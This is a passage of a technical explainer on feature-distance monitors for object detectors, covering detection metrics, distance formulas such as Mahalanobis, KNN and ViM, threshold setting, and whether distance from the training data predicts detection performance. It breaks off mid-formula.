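# Feature-distance monitoring of object detectors: does distance from the training data predict detection performance?

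## What an object detector does and what a feature-distance monitor claims

An object detector is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a box around the object, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. Automated vehicles and surveillance systems depend on detectors, which sometimes miss objects without any sign of an error. A feature-distance monitor is a smaller program that runs beside the detector. It compares the detector's internal description of the current image with its descriptions of the training images, and raises an alarm when they are far apart. The monitor is useful only if the detector performs worse on images that are further from the training data.

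### From image to boxes

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) monitors YOLOv8l, a detector that works on images of 640 × 640 pixels. The first part of such a network, the backbone, turns the pixels into feature maps, which are grids where each cell holds a few hundred numbers about one patch of the image. Early maps are fine-grained and carry detail such as edges, while later maps are coarser and carry more about what the scene contains. A middle part, the neck, then mixes the coarse and fine maps, and a head predicts boxes and classes from the result at several scales. *Communication-Efficient Model-Distributed Inference for CBRS Radar Detection at the Edge* (2026) describes this arrangement as common to modern YOLO detectors.

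In YOLOv8l, the neck produces three maps: one with 80 × 80 cells for small objects, one with 40 × 40 for medium objects, and one with 20 × 20 for large objects. The finest map holds 256 numbers per cell, about 1.6 million in all, so a monitor usually condenses it before comparing images. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) condenses its backbone maps by averaging each number over all the cells, which would reduce this map to 256 numbers. A distant pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 40 tall covers only about 10 of the map's 6,400 cells, so the pedestrian's presence or absence hardly changes the average.

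The head proposes far more boxes than needed, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold and discards the boxes that score below it. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the real objects but also makes more mistakes.

### Scoring the boxes

To decide whether a box is right, evaluators measure its overlap with the box that a human annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

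$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If both boxes are 100 × 100 pixels and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Most evaluations require at least 0.5, so the predicted box would pass. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a runway detector for landing aircraft and requires 0.7, so the same box would fail.

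A box that matches a real object of its class is a true positive. A box that matches nothing is a false positive, and a real object without a matching box is a false negative, or miss. Suppose the detector keeps three boxes on the street photograph, two on pedestrians and one on a litter bin. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 2/3. Its recall, the share of real objects that it finds, is 2/4 because it finds two of the four.

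Recall usually matters more for safety. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of street obstacles for a device that warns visually impaired or distracted pedestrians, explains that a false positive causes a needless vibration, whereas a miss means the user walks into an obstacle. Even recall can be misleading when it is calculated over all classes together. People and cars make up 36.2% of the objects in that benchmark's test images, so a detector could have high overall recall and still miss every fire hydrant. Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, add that a miss gives no sign that anything is wrong. A second sensor can check a box that the detector has drawn, but nothing prompts a check where it drew none.

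Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, so the standard score, mean average precision (mAP), combines results from all thresholds. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation. Evaluators match boxes to real objects in every image, put all the boxes of one class into a single list, and sort it by confidence. They then recalculate precision and recall at each step down the list. Suppose the images contain four pedestrians and the sorted boxes are right (0.9), right (0.8), wrong (0.6) and right (0.5). Precision is 100% until recall reaches 50%, and it is 75% when recall reaches 75%. Recall goes no higher because the detector misses the fourth pedestrian. The area under the precision-recall curve, after the usual smoothing of dips, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. This is the average precision for pedestrians, and the mAP is the mean over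 all classes. On COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs, evaluators also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

The sorted list does not record which image a box came from, so mAP is a property of a set of images. *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy case with three images and two detectors. One detector returns nothing on two of the images, yet both get the same mAP. One can compute mAP on a single image, but the result is a rough guide. When Otani and colleagues had annotators choose the better of two detection results, single-image mAP agreed with the annotators in 70% of 772 cases. Their own measure, the cost of correcting every error in the image, agreed in 81%, though they picked its settings on those same cases.

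Studies of single frames therefore use simpler measures, such as recall for one image (the share of its objects that the detector finds) or a pass/fail label. Keser and Knoll fail a frame if the detector misses any object, Zimmermann and colleagues fail it only for a missed person, and Dario and colleagues fail it for a false positive as well. Crowded frames are more likely to fail. If a detector finds each object with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a frame with one object fails 10% of the time and a frame with twenty fails 88% of the time. A monitor could therefore predict pass/fail labels well just by flagging crowded frames.

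### Why the confidence score is a poor alarm

The detector already gives each box a confidence score, and the simplest monitor would flag low scores. Keser and Knoll note that these scores are often poorly calibrated, so boxes with a score of 0.9 need not be right 90% of the time. Better calibration would not fix the bigger problem, which is that the detector scores only the boxes it predicts, so an object without a box has no score.

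Suppose that on a clear day a detector gives four pedestrians scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55. In fog, the scores for the two near pedestrians fall to 0.85 and 0.8, and the two far ones fall below the threshold and are dropped from the output. The average score in the output rises from 0.74 to 0.83, even though recall has halved. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a badly degraded image yields no boxes at all. The output is then the same as for an empty street, with no low score to reveal the failure.

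Kees and colleagues found a similar result. They trained a YOLOv11 model to detect pedestrians, fixed its confidence threshold at 0.7, and measured how far each test image differed from the training images in properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. Precision was high on the images that differed most, meaning that most of the boxes above the threshold were correct, but those boxes did not reveal the pedestrians the model had missed.

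An image-level feature distance, which is one number for the whole image, does not have this gap because the backbone produces features whether or not the head produces boxes. A box-level distance is computed for each predicted object, so it has the same gap as confidence.

### Unfamiliar images and the alarm rule

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a source or condition that the training data do not represent. An image can be OOD in two main ways. Under covariate shift, the image looks different but the object classes stay the same, as with fog, blur or another camera. Under semantic shift, the image contains objects whose class is absent from the training labels, such as a horse shown to a detector trained on cars and people.

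The distinction matters more for detectors than for classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs, where every available label is wrong. A detector can handle the horse correctly by drawing no box around it. It may still find every car and person nearby, so a semantic shift can make an image very unusual without lowering recall. Fog can lower recall because it hides the cars and people that the detector is supposed to find.

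The monitor works in two stages. Before deployment, its builder runs the detector on the training images and stores their features, or a summary of them. In operation, the monitor computes the distance $d(x)$ between the features of the new image $x$ and the stored ones (in the simplest case, the straight-line distance to the nearest stored image) and applies one rule:

$$\text{raise an alarm if } d(x) > \tau$$

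The threshold $\tau$ usually comes from clean images alone. Becker and colleagues choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set $\tau$ to match it on clean validation images. With 1,000 such images and a target of 5%, they would set $\tau$ so that 50 images have distances above it. A change of camera may require a new threshold. This procedure controls the false-alarm rate on ordinary images, but it does not use detector errors, so it does not guarantee how many of them the monitor will catch. The monitor adds little running time because the detector already computes most of what the monitor needs. Becker and colleagues' version, which passes the features through a small extra network, adds 0.67 milliseconds to a 4.87-millisecond detector pass.

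### Three ways to grade a monitor

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random positive case, meaning one it is supposed to catch, than to a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50% on average. For example, suppose a detector failed on three frames with distances 9, 7 and 4, and succeeded on three with distances 6, 3 and 2. The failure has the larger distance in eight of the nine possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

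FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive cases. With 20 failures as the positive cases and 100 successes as the negative ones, one lowers the threshold until 19 failures exceed it. If 30 successes also exceed it, the FPR95 is 30%.

The FPR95 changes when the two classes swap roles, so it is close to useless unless the positive class is stated. The monitor of Becker and colleagues had an AUROC of 88.6% at telling clean COCO images from mildly corrupted ones. With the corrupted images as the positive class, its FPR95 was 57%, meaning that it falsely flagged 57% of the clean images when it caught 95% of the corrupted ones. With the clean images as the positive class, the same scores give an FPR95 of 26%, meaning that the monitor accepts 26% of the corrupted images when it accepts 95% of the clean ones. A monitor with an AUROC that sounds good can therefore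 still raise too many false alarms for practical use.

Neither metric measures anything about the detector unless the positive cases are detector errors. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark with unknown objects, makes the related criticism that the two metrics give little insight into whether the detector finds those objects at all.

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to +1 (identical). It suits comparisons between conditions, a condition being a group of images that share one source of shift, such as dense fog or blur at severity 3. Pooling detections over a whole group also makes proper precision and recall curves possible, which is how *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) treats its conditions. Here are four invented ones:

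| Condition | Mean feature distance | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.0 | 42 |
| Rain | 1.4 | 35 |
| Fog | 2.1 | 38 |
| Heavy snow | 3.0 | 20 |

A perfect reversal would give −1, but rain and fog are out of order, so the correlation is −0.8. (Some studies correlate distance with the *loss* of mAP, which flips the sign.) Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values, so it can be high even when the relation is far from a straight line. Becker and colleagues compared how separable a degradation was from clean images with how much mAP the detector lost to it, over 120 combinations of degradation and severity. The Spearman correlation was 0.85. The Pearson correlation, which measures fit to a straight line, was only 0.41, because separability levels off near 100% while the losses keep varying. Users of such a monitor can tell which of two degradations is probably worse, but not how many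 points of mAP the detector will lose to it.

### Unusual is not the same as wrong

The alarm is based on the monotonic hypothesis, the assumption that detection performance never rises, and generally falls, as feature distance grows. In the table above, performance generally falls with distance, but it rises once, between rain and fog, which violates the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is needed because whether an image is unusual and whether the detector is wrong on it are separate questions. Dario and colleagues call an unusual image out-of-distribution and an image that the model gets wrong out-of-model-scope. In their runway experiment, the detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic landing images. A monitor that used only image properties (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) flagged 19.1% of the images as unusual. The detector was wrong on 21% of the flagged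 images, barely more than its error rate on all the images. When the experimenters added fog at the highest severity, the monitor flagged 95% of the images, and the detector was right on 70% of those.

A different monitor in the same experiment checked the detector's internal values against the ranges that correct detections had produced. It flagged 10.6% of the original images, and the detector was wrong on 38% of those. This is one small detector on one task, but it gives some reason to monitor the detector's internal values. It also matters for testing feature-distance monitors, because an unusual feature vector may come from an unusual image or from an error in how the detector processed an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate monitors of this kind against the detector's errors.

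Feature distance does not even reliably indicate that an image is unusual. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and a standard feature distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%. A detector's features also come from training on a fixed set of classes, so an unfamiliar object could likewise fall close to the stored data and raise no alarm.

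Becker and colleagues say that their distance does not determine how well the detector performs on a single image. Some degraded images stay easy, and some failures happen in perfect conditions because of what is in the scene. The monotonic hypothesis could therefore hold for averages over whole conditions, with fog worse than rain and rain worse than clear weather, but still be of little help in deciding whether the detector has missed someone in the current frame.

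## How the distance is computed

The designer of a feature-distance monitor chooses which layers to read, how to condense their feature maps, whether to rescale the result, what to keep from the training data, and which formula to use to compare a new image with it. Two monitors on the same detector can rank the same images differently if they differ in these choices. The monotonic hypothesis can therefore hold for one distance and fail for another. Most of the formulas below come from work on classifiers, where each image has a single label, and some need changes to work with detectors.

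### Choosing the layers

A monitor can use features from the early layers, which hold fine detail, from the later layers, or from both. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that using both worked much better than using the final features alone. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether a distance could detect photographs of house numbers. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the distance computed from the final features detected 54.5% of the house numbers, while a weighted sum of the distances from all layers detected 91.5%.

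Becker and colleagues took unmodified features from YOLOv10-m, an object detector, and measured how far each image's features lay from the average for clean images. For images at the highest corruption severity, using six layers instead of only the last backbone layer also raised the AUROC, from 65% to 80%.

Using more layers can also make out-of-distribution detection worse. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a classifier trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Adding features from three earlier convolutional layers to the final features raised the AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% on very different images, such as digits and textures, but lowered it from 79.6% to 77.1% on ordinary photographs of other classes. Those photographs have much the same edges and textures as the training images,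 so the earlier layers mostly added noise.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) recommends using the last stage of the backbone for unfamiliar objects. This stage is deep enough to describe objects, but it comes before the neck and head, which serve only to find the training classes and need not preserve what makes an unknown object different. A monitor for fog or blur probably needs earlier layers as well. But early layers also respond to changes that the detector has learned to ignore, so the distance can grow while performance stays the same.

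### What pooling hides

The usual way to condense a feature map is the averaging over cells described earlier, known as global average pooling. It gives one average per channel, a channel being one of the numbers stored in every cell. Take an object 64 pixels wide and 64 tall. In an 80 × 80 map of a 640-pixel image, it covers 64 of the 6,400 cells. If it raises a channel by 5 in those cells, the average rises by

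$$\frac{64 \times 5}{6400} = 0.05$$

which is 1% of the local change. A thin haze that raises the same channel by only 0.5, but in every cell, moves the average by 0.5, or ten times as much. Coarser maps do not help, because the object covers 4 of the 400 cells in a 20 × 20 map, which is again 1%. An average-pooled distance is thus much better suited to weather and camera faults than to one half-hidden pedestrian.

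Several methods keep more local detail. Yahiaoui and colleagues record each channel's lowest value, highest value and share of positive cells. A single cell can change the highest value. Becker and colleagues use attention pooling, which learns to give some cells more weight than others. When they replaced it with plain averaging, their AUROC fell from 88.6% to 85.5% on the mildest corruptions and from 97.1% to 96.3% on the most severe. The loss may have been small because most of their corruptions affect the whole image, and averaging handles such changes well.

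*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) uses a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, and compares each cell of the feature map with a library of cells from the training images, without pooling. This produces a map showing which parts of the scene are unusual. An 80 × 80 feature map requires 6,400 searches per image instead of one, and an image-level alarm still needs a rule for reducing the output map to one number.

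### One vector for each predicted object

Box-level distances avoid the dilution by using only the features inside a box. PLUM, the version by Lee, Park and Kang, lays a 7 × 7 grid over the box, interpolates between neighbouring cells of the backbone map at each grid position, and averages the 49 results. The average still reflects some of the surroundings, because each cell of a deep map draws on a patch of the image that can extend well beyond the box.

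How easily one can assign features to a box depends on the detector. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each region from the features inside it, so every prediction comes with a region and its features. Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, has no region proposals. It starts from a set of vectors called queries, and each query gathers information from various places in the image before it produces a box. The final query vector corresponds to one prediction but not to a single image region, and the layers that produce it are specialized for the training classes. Lee, Park and Kang therefore use the output box to crop the backbone's feature map, so the monitor gets the wrong features if the detector misplaces the box.

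*FindMeIfYouCan* instead uses the vector just before the output layer, which is available for each prediction of Faster R-CNN and of RT-DETR, another transformer. YOLOv8 has no set of internal features that links directly to a predicted object, so for that detector the paper tests only scores based on the class outputs.

Distances can also vary with box size, which makes boxes of different sizes hard to compare. Lee, Park and Kang illustrate this with an artificial case in which half the boxes are small and half are large. Correctly recognised objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones. Unfamiliar objects average 2 more in both groups, and the standard deviation is 1 throughout. A single ranking of all boxes has an AUROC of only 71%, because a familiar object in a small box nearly always has a larger distance than an unfamiliar one in a large box. Comparing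 each box only with others of its size raises the AUROC to 92%. PLUM does this with four size levels, and also treats boxes that touch the edge of the image separately.

### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line (Euclidean) distance treats all features alike. But some features vary a lot between ordinary images and others hardly change, so a deviation that is routine in one feature may be very unusual in another. The Mahalanobis distance measures deviations relative to their normal spread:

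$$d_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of the new image, $\mu$ is the mean of the training vectors, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The point (2, 0) has a Euclidean distance of 2 and a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{2^2/4} = 1$. The point (0, 1) has a Euclidean distance of 1 and a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{1^2/0.25} = 2$, so it is closer to the mean than (2, 0) in Euclidean distance but farther in Mahalanobis distance. If the detector does worse on the image at (0, 1), the monotonic hypothesis holds on this pair for the Mahalanobis distance but not for the Euclidean distance.

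This version fits a single Gaussian, or bell-shaped cloud, to all the training data. Lee and colleagues introduced a class-wise version, which gives each class $c$ its own mean $\mu_c$ and takes the distance to the nearest:

$$d(z) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The class-wise version uses one covariance matrix for all classes, computed from the scatter of the training vectors around their own class means. The formula omits the square root, which does not affect the ranking. PLUM uses the class-wise version, which suits single objects. A street scene with cars, people and bicycles has no single class, so the single Gaussian is more natural for whole images. A third variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the single-Gaussian distance from the class-wise one and is meant for out-of-distribution inputs that closely resemble the training data.

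Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by linking it to the softmax layer, which turns a classifier's final features into class probabilities. If the features of each class formed a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds had the same shape, the ideal classifier would have exactly the form of a softmax layer. But a network can have a softmax layer without having Gaussian features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class for normality, and the features failed the test.

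The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ can also be unreliable. With thousands of features, some directions will have almost no variance in the training sample, and tiny deviations along them then dominate the distance. If the estimated variance is 0.0001, a deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance. PLUM reduces this problem by shrinkage, which mixes the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

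$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\rho)\,\Sigma + \rho\, m I$$

where $m$ is the average variance and a standard formula sets $\rho$ from the data. With $m = 1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the variance in that direction becomes about 0.0101, and the same deviation adds only about 1.

### Why feature length can mislead the monitor

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, investigated why the class-wise distance works well on some classifiers and badly on others of similar accuracy. They traced much of the difference to the length of the feature vectors, $\|z\|_2$. In the classifiers where the method did badly, length varied far more, both within and between classes, than the Gaussian model allows. Longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not the input was OOD. The monitor caught more OOD inputs when Müller and Hein lengthened those inputs' feature vectors, and fewer when they shortened them.

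For example, suppose one class has its mean at (10, 0) and another at (0, 3), with a shared variance of 4 in each direction. An OOD input's feature vector points down and to the left, away from both classes. If the vector has length 10, its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class is 6.2. If it has length 1, the distance is only 1.9. Under the Gaussian model, 95% of the inputs from a class lie within 2.4 of its mean, so the short vector passes as normal. A very short vector is close to the origin whatever its direction, so it can't be much further from the nearest class mean than the origin is.

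Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance, and does the same to each new input:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|_2}$$

The two OOD vectors in the example then become identical, and both lie far from the two classes. Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with five sets of OOD images. With normal images as the positive class, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, so fewer OOD images were mistaken for normal ones. Three classifiers did not benefit. Two of them already had feature lengths close to what the Gaussian model predicts, and the FPR95 of one of these two rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

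The clearest improvement was on artificial images that should be easy to reject, such as plain black or single-colour ones, which produce weak activations and so short vectors. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the monitor accepted at least 10% of such images. On three classifiers, the original distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of 17 tests, while Mahalanobis++ failed none. A covered lens or very dense fog also gives a nearly uniform image, so a detector monitor without normalisation could plausibly miss some of the worst conditions it meets. It would then assign the smallest distances to images where the detector finds nothing, which would badly break the monotonic hypothesis.

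Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that normalisation makes a monitor less sensitive to shifts that mainly change the size of the features and not their proportions. When a monitor joins several layers, it also matters whether each layer or the joined vector is normalised. If one layer's vector has length 100 and another's has length 1, rescaling the joined vector leaves the second layer with about 0.01% of the squared length. Becker and colleagues avoid this in their test of unmodified features by normalising each layer before joining them.

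### Nearest neighbours and prototypes

The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) distance makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Sun and colleagues store the normalised vector of every training image and measure how far the new vector is from the $k$-th closest:

$$r_k(z) = \|\hat z - \hat z_{(k)}\|_2$$

Using a larger $k$ prevents one odd training image from making its whole neighbourhood look familiar. If $k$ is too large, though, a rare but legitimate condition looks unusual. For example, if only 30 training images show snow and $k = 50$, at least 20 of a new snowy image's 50 nearest neighbours will be images without snow. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

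On a CIFAR-10 classifier, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29%, against 38% for the Mahalanobis distance, again with normal images as the positive class. Mahalanobis did better on house-number images, with an FPR95 of 9% against 28% for KNN, but worse on pictures of places, with 84% against 48%. Some of KNN's average advantage may come from normalisation, which Sun and colleagues found essential to KNN. When Müller and Hein normalised both methods, Mahalanobis++ averaged 34.9% and KNN 48.9%.

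The cheapest option is to store only one vector, a prototype $p$ of the normal data, and use the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two vectors:

$$d_{\cos}(z) = 1 - \hat z^\top \hat p$$

A single prototype works badly if the training data fall into separate groups. Suppose that day images point in one direction and night images point at right angles to it. The prototype lies halfway between them, and every ordinary image has a cosine distance of 0.29 from it. An image exactly halfway between the groups has a distance of 0 even though it resembles none of the training images. KNN would give that image a distance of 0.77 from its nearest neighbours and would probably flag it.

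Becker and colleagues use a prototype but first train a small network to rearrange the features. They apply the same chain of distortions, such as blur followed by noise, to two different photographs, and train the network to place the two results close together and away from images with other distortions. Clean images then form one compact group whatever they show, which suits a single prototype. The detector does not change. Their distance therefore measures image damage in a space built for that purpose, and evidence for it does not necessarily apply to distances in the detector's original features.

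### Residuals, correlations and densities

The ViM score, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, starts from the observation that training features mostly vary along a limited number of directions. These directions span the principal subspace. The residual is the part of a new vector that lies outside it:

$$R(z) = \|(I - PP^\top)(z - o)\|_2$$

where the columns of $P$ are the main directions and $o$ is an origin that the method calculates from the classifier's last layer. In the two-feature example above, with only the first direction kept and the origin at (0, 0), the point (0, 1) has a residual of 1 and the point (2, 0) has a residual of 0. So does (100, 0), which no training image resembles. The residual measures new kinds of variation and is blind to extreme amounts of the familiar kind.

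The full ViM score also uses the class outputs. ViM multiplies the residual by a constant $\alpha$, treats the result as the raw score of an extra "unknown" class, and uses that class's softmax probability as the final score. *In or Out?* (2023) gives $\alpha$ as the sum of each training example's largest class score, divided by the sum of the residuals, which puts the residuals and class scores on the same scale. A whole image with several objects has no single set of class scores, so the residual transfers most directly to image-level monitoring.

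Gram matrices describe which channels are active together. If $F$ is a feature map with one row per channel and one column per cell, then

$$G = FF^\top$$

and the entry $G_{ij}$ is the sum over all cells of channel $i$ times channel $j$. Such correlations reflect texture and style more than the positions of objects. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, record the lowest and highest value of every entry in the training data, separately for each predicted class. They also use higher-order versions, $(F^pF^{p\top})^{1/p}$, which give more weight to strong activations. The deviation of an entry $v$ from its range, as *A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources* (2020) writes it out, is

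$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v_{\min} \le v \le v_{\max} \\ (v_{\min} - v)/|v_{\min}| & \text{if } v < v_{\min} \\ (v - v_{\max})/|v_{\max}| & \text{if } v > v_{\max} \end{cases}$$

If the recorded range is 2 to 10, a value of 13 has a deviation of 0.3 and a value of 1 has a deviation of 0.5. The monitor adds up the deviations in each layer, divides each layer's total by its average on validation images, and adds the results.

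Sastry and Oore found that these ranges work very well for inputs far from the training data but less well for fine distinctions, such as telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The matrix may not be the important part. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) replaced it with the maximum of each channel and adjusted the deviation formula, and detection improved slightly with much less computation.

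A normalizing flow is a second neural network that learns the density of the training features, meaning how common each region of feature space is. It learns a reversible function $f$ that turns the features into a standard Gaussian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) gives the density as

$$\log p(z) = \log p_{\mathcal N}(f(z)) + \log |\det J_f(z)|$$

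The first term is the Gaussian density at the transformed point, and the second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space there. For example, $f(z) = z/2$ turns a single Gaussian feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 into a standard Gaussian. The density at $z = 2$ is then the standard Gaussian density at 1 (0.242) times ½, or 0.121. The monitor uses $-\log p(z)$ as its distance. If $f$ is linear, this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so a flow can be seen as a Mahalanobis distance that also fits curved or lumpy data.

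In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) fit a flow to a frozen classifier's features in only one pass through the training data. The flow separated ImageNet from images of textures with an AUROC of 98.2%. Flows are less promising for detectors, because detector feature maps are so large that they usually have to be pooled first. Becker and colleagues also warn that density models can rate a degraded image as more probable than a clean image of a new scene.

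When there are many features, high density does not reliably show that an input is ordinary. Under a Gaussian model with 768 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input averages 768, so its distance is about 28. An input at the mean has a distance of 0 and the highest possible density, but almost no ordinary inputs are near the mean. An alarm that responds only to large distances will never flag an input there.

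### Recorded ranges

A simpler monitor checks only whether the features stay within the ranges seen in training. *Outside the Box* (2019) introduced this method, known as box abstraction. It divides the training vectors of each class into clusters and records the minimum and maximum of every feature in each cluster. These ranges define a box in feature space, which is unrelated to the boxes that a detector draws. The monitor raises an alarm if a new vector falls outside all the boxes of its predicted class. The runway monitor in the previous section, which compared internal values with those from correct detections, uses the same idea.

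The box test gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it cannot rank images, and the monotonic hypothesis hardly applies to it. The test also becomes too strict as the number of features grows. If a cluster has 1,000 training vectors, a new vector from the same source has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside their range in any one feature. With 2,000 independent features, it will fall outside the range in about four on average and will stay inside the box only about 2% of the time.

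Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, the method of Yahiaoui and colleagues, turns the test into a distance. One version counts the features outside their range, and another adds up how far outside they are. Both use the score for the best-fitting cluster. If the ranges are 0 to 4 and 1 to 3, the vector (7, 2) has a count of 1 and a total excess of 3. A threshold on the count can allow for the few violations that normal images produce. When the predicted class is uncertain, the method averages the scores across classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

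### Cost and choice of formula

The methods differ greatly in what they store and compute. The figures below are for 100,000 training images and 768-feature vectors, except for the Gram matrix, whose figures are for one 80 × 80 map with 256 channels.

| Distance | What the monitor stores | Numbers stored | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to a prototype | one vector | 768 | 768 |
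| Recorded ranges, one cluster | minimum and maximum per feature | 1,536 | none, only comparisons |
| Gram matrix, one order | minimum and maximum per channel pair | 66,000 | 210 million |
| ViM residual, 256 directions | main directions and origin | 197,000 | 390,000 |
| Mahalanobis, single Gaussian | mean and inverse covariance | 591,000 | 591,000 |
| KNN, exact search | all training vectors | 77 million | 77 million |

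The compute and memory a flow needs depend on the size of the extra network. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images, so KNN is faster in practice than it looks in the table. However, KNN requires shipping about 300 megabytes of training features with the detector, while the single Gaussian needs about 2.4 megabytes.

No single score is the most accurate in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on image classifiers. Scores based on residuals and reconstruction mostly led on vision transformers. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes led when the out-of-distribution images resembled the training data, and scores based on feature geometry caught up as the shift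 grew. The rankings correlated with how tightly each class's features clustered. A distance that works on one detector may therefore do poorly on one with a different architecture or training method, or even on the same detector after retraining.

### Setting the threshold

The last step is to set the threshold from an accepted false-alarm rate $\alpha$. For KNN, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) does this with the reference images, using each one's distance to its $k$-th neighbour. If the reference images are also the detector's training images, the threshold may be too low. The network has adjusted its features to those images, so new images from the same source tend to lie slightly further from them and cause more false alarms than planned. Setting the threshold on held-out ID images avoids this problem.

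PLUM turns the distance into a rank. For a new box with distance $d$ and $n$ reference boxes of the same size level and edge contact, it computes

$$u = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference distances} \ge d\}}{n+1}$$

and raises an alarm if $u < \alpha$. With 999 reference boxes, 20 of them at least as far out as the new one, $u$ is 0.021, which triggers an alarm at $\alpha = 0.05$. If the new box comes from the same source as held-out reference boxes, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ in every size group, whatever the shape of the distribution. This guarantee requires the boxes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive video frames are nearly copies of one another, so 10,000 frames from one drive on a sunny afternoon are a much weaker basis for a threshold than the same number spread over many drives.

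## Theory: why distance might track performance and why it need not

No single paper seems to have introduced the monotonic hypothesis, but anyone who uses a distance threshold as an alarm assumes it. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes SafeML, a monitoring method that measures the statistical distance between new data and the training data and uses it to estimate how much performance may have dropped. The original method had no rule for choosing a threshold, so *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes one. In chemistry, *A semi-supervised learning framework for quantitative structure-activity regression modelling* (2020) estimates how quickly predictions worsen as compounds become less like the labelled ones. For models of molecular binding, *CaliPPer* (2026) sorts test cases into four to eight bins by distance and checks whether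 performance falls from bin to bin.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that methods using only feature distances or densities assume that an input's position in feature space carries information about whether the neural network's prediction is correct. They consider this arguably true, but add that features also carry other information, which makes them a poor guide to correctness.

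### Three versions of the hypothesis

The condition version compares groups of images. If $\bar d_A$ and $\bar d_B$ are the mean feature distances of conditions A and B, then

$$\bar d_A < \bar d_B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{mAP}_A \ge \text{mAP}_B$$

The image version compares single images. Let $e(x)$ be the detector's error on image $x$, for example 1 minus its recall. The image version holds if the average error at distance $t$,

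$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}[\,e(x) \mid d(x) = t\,]$$

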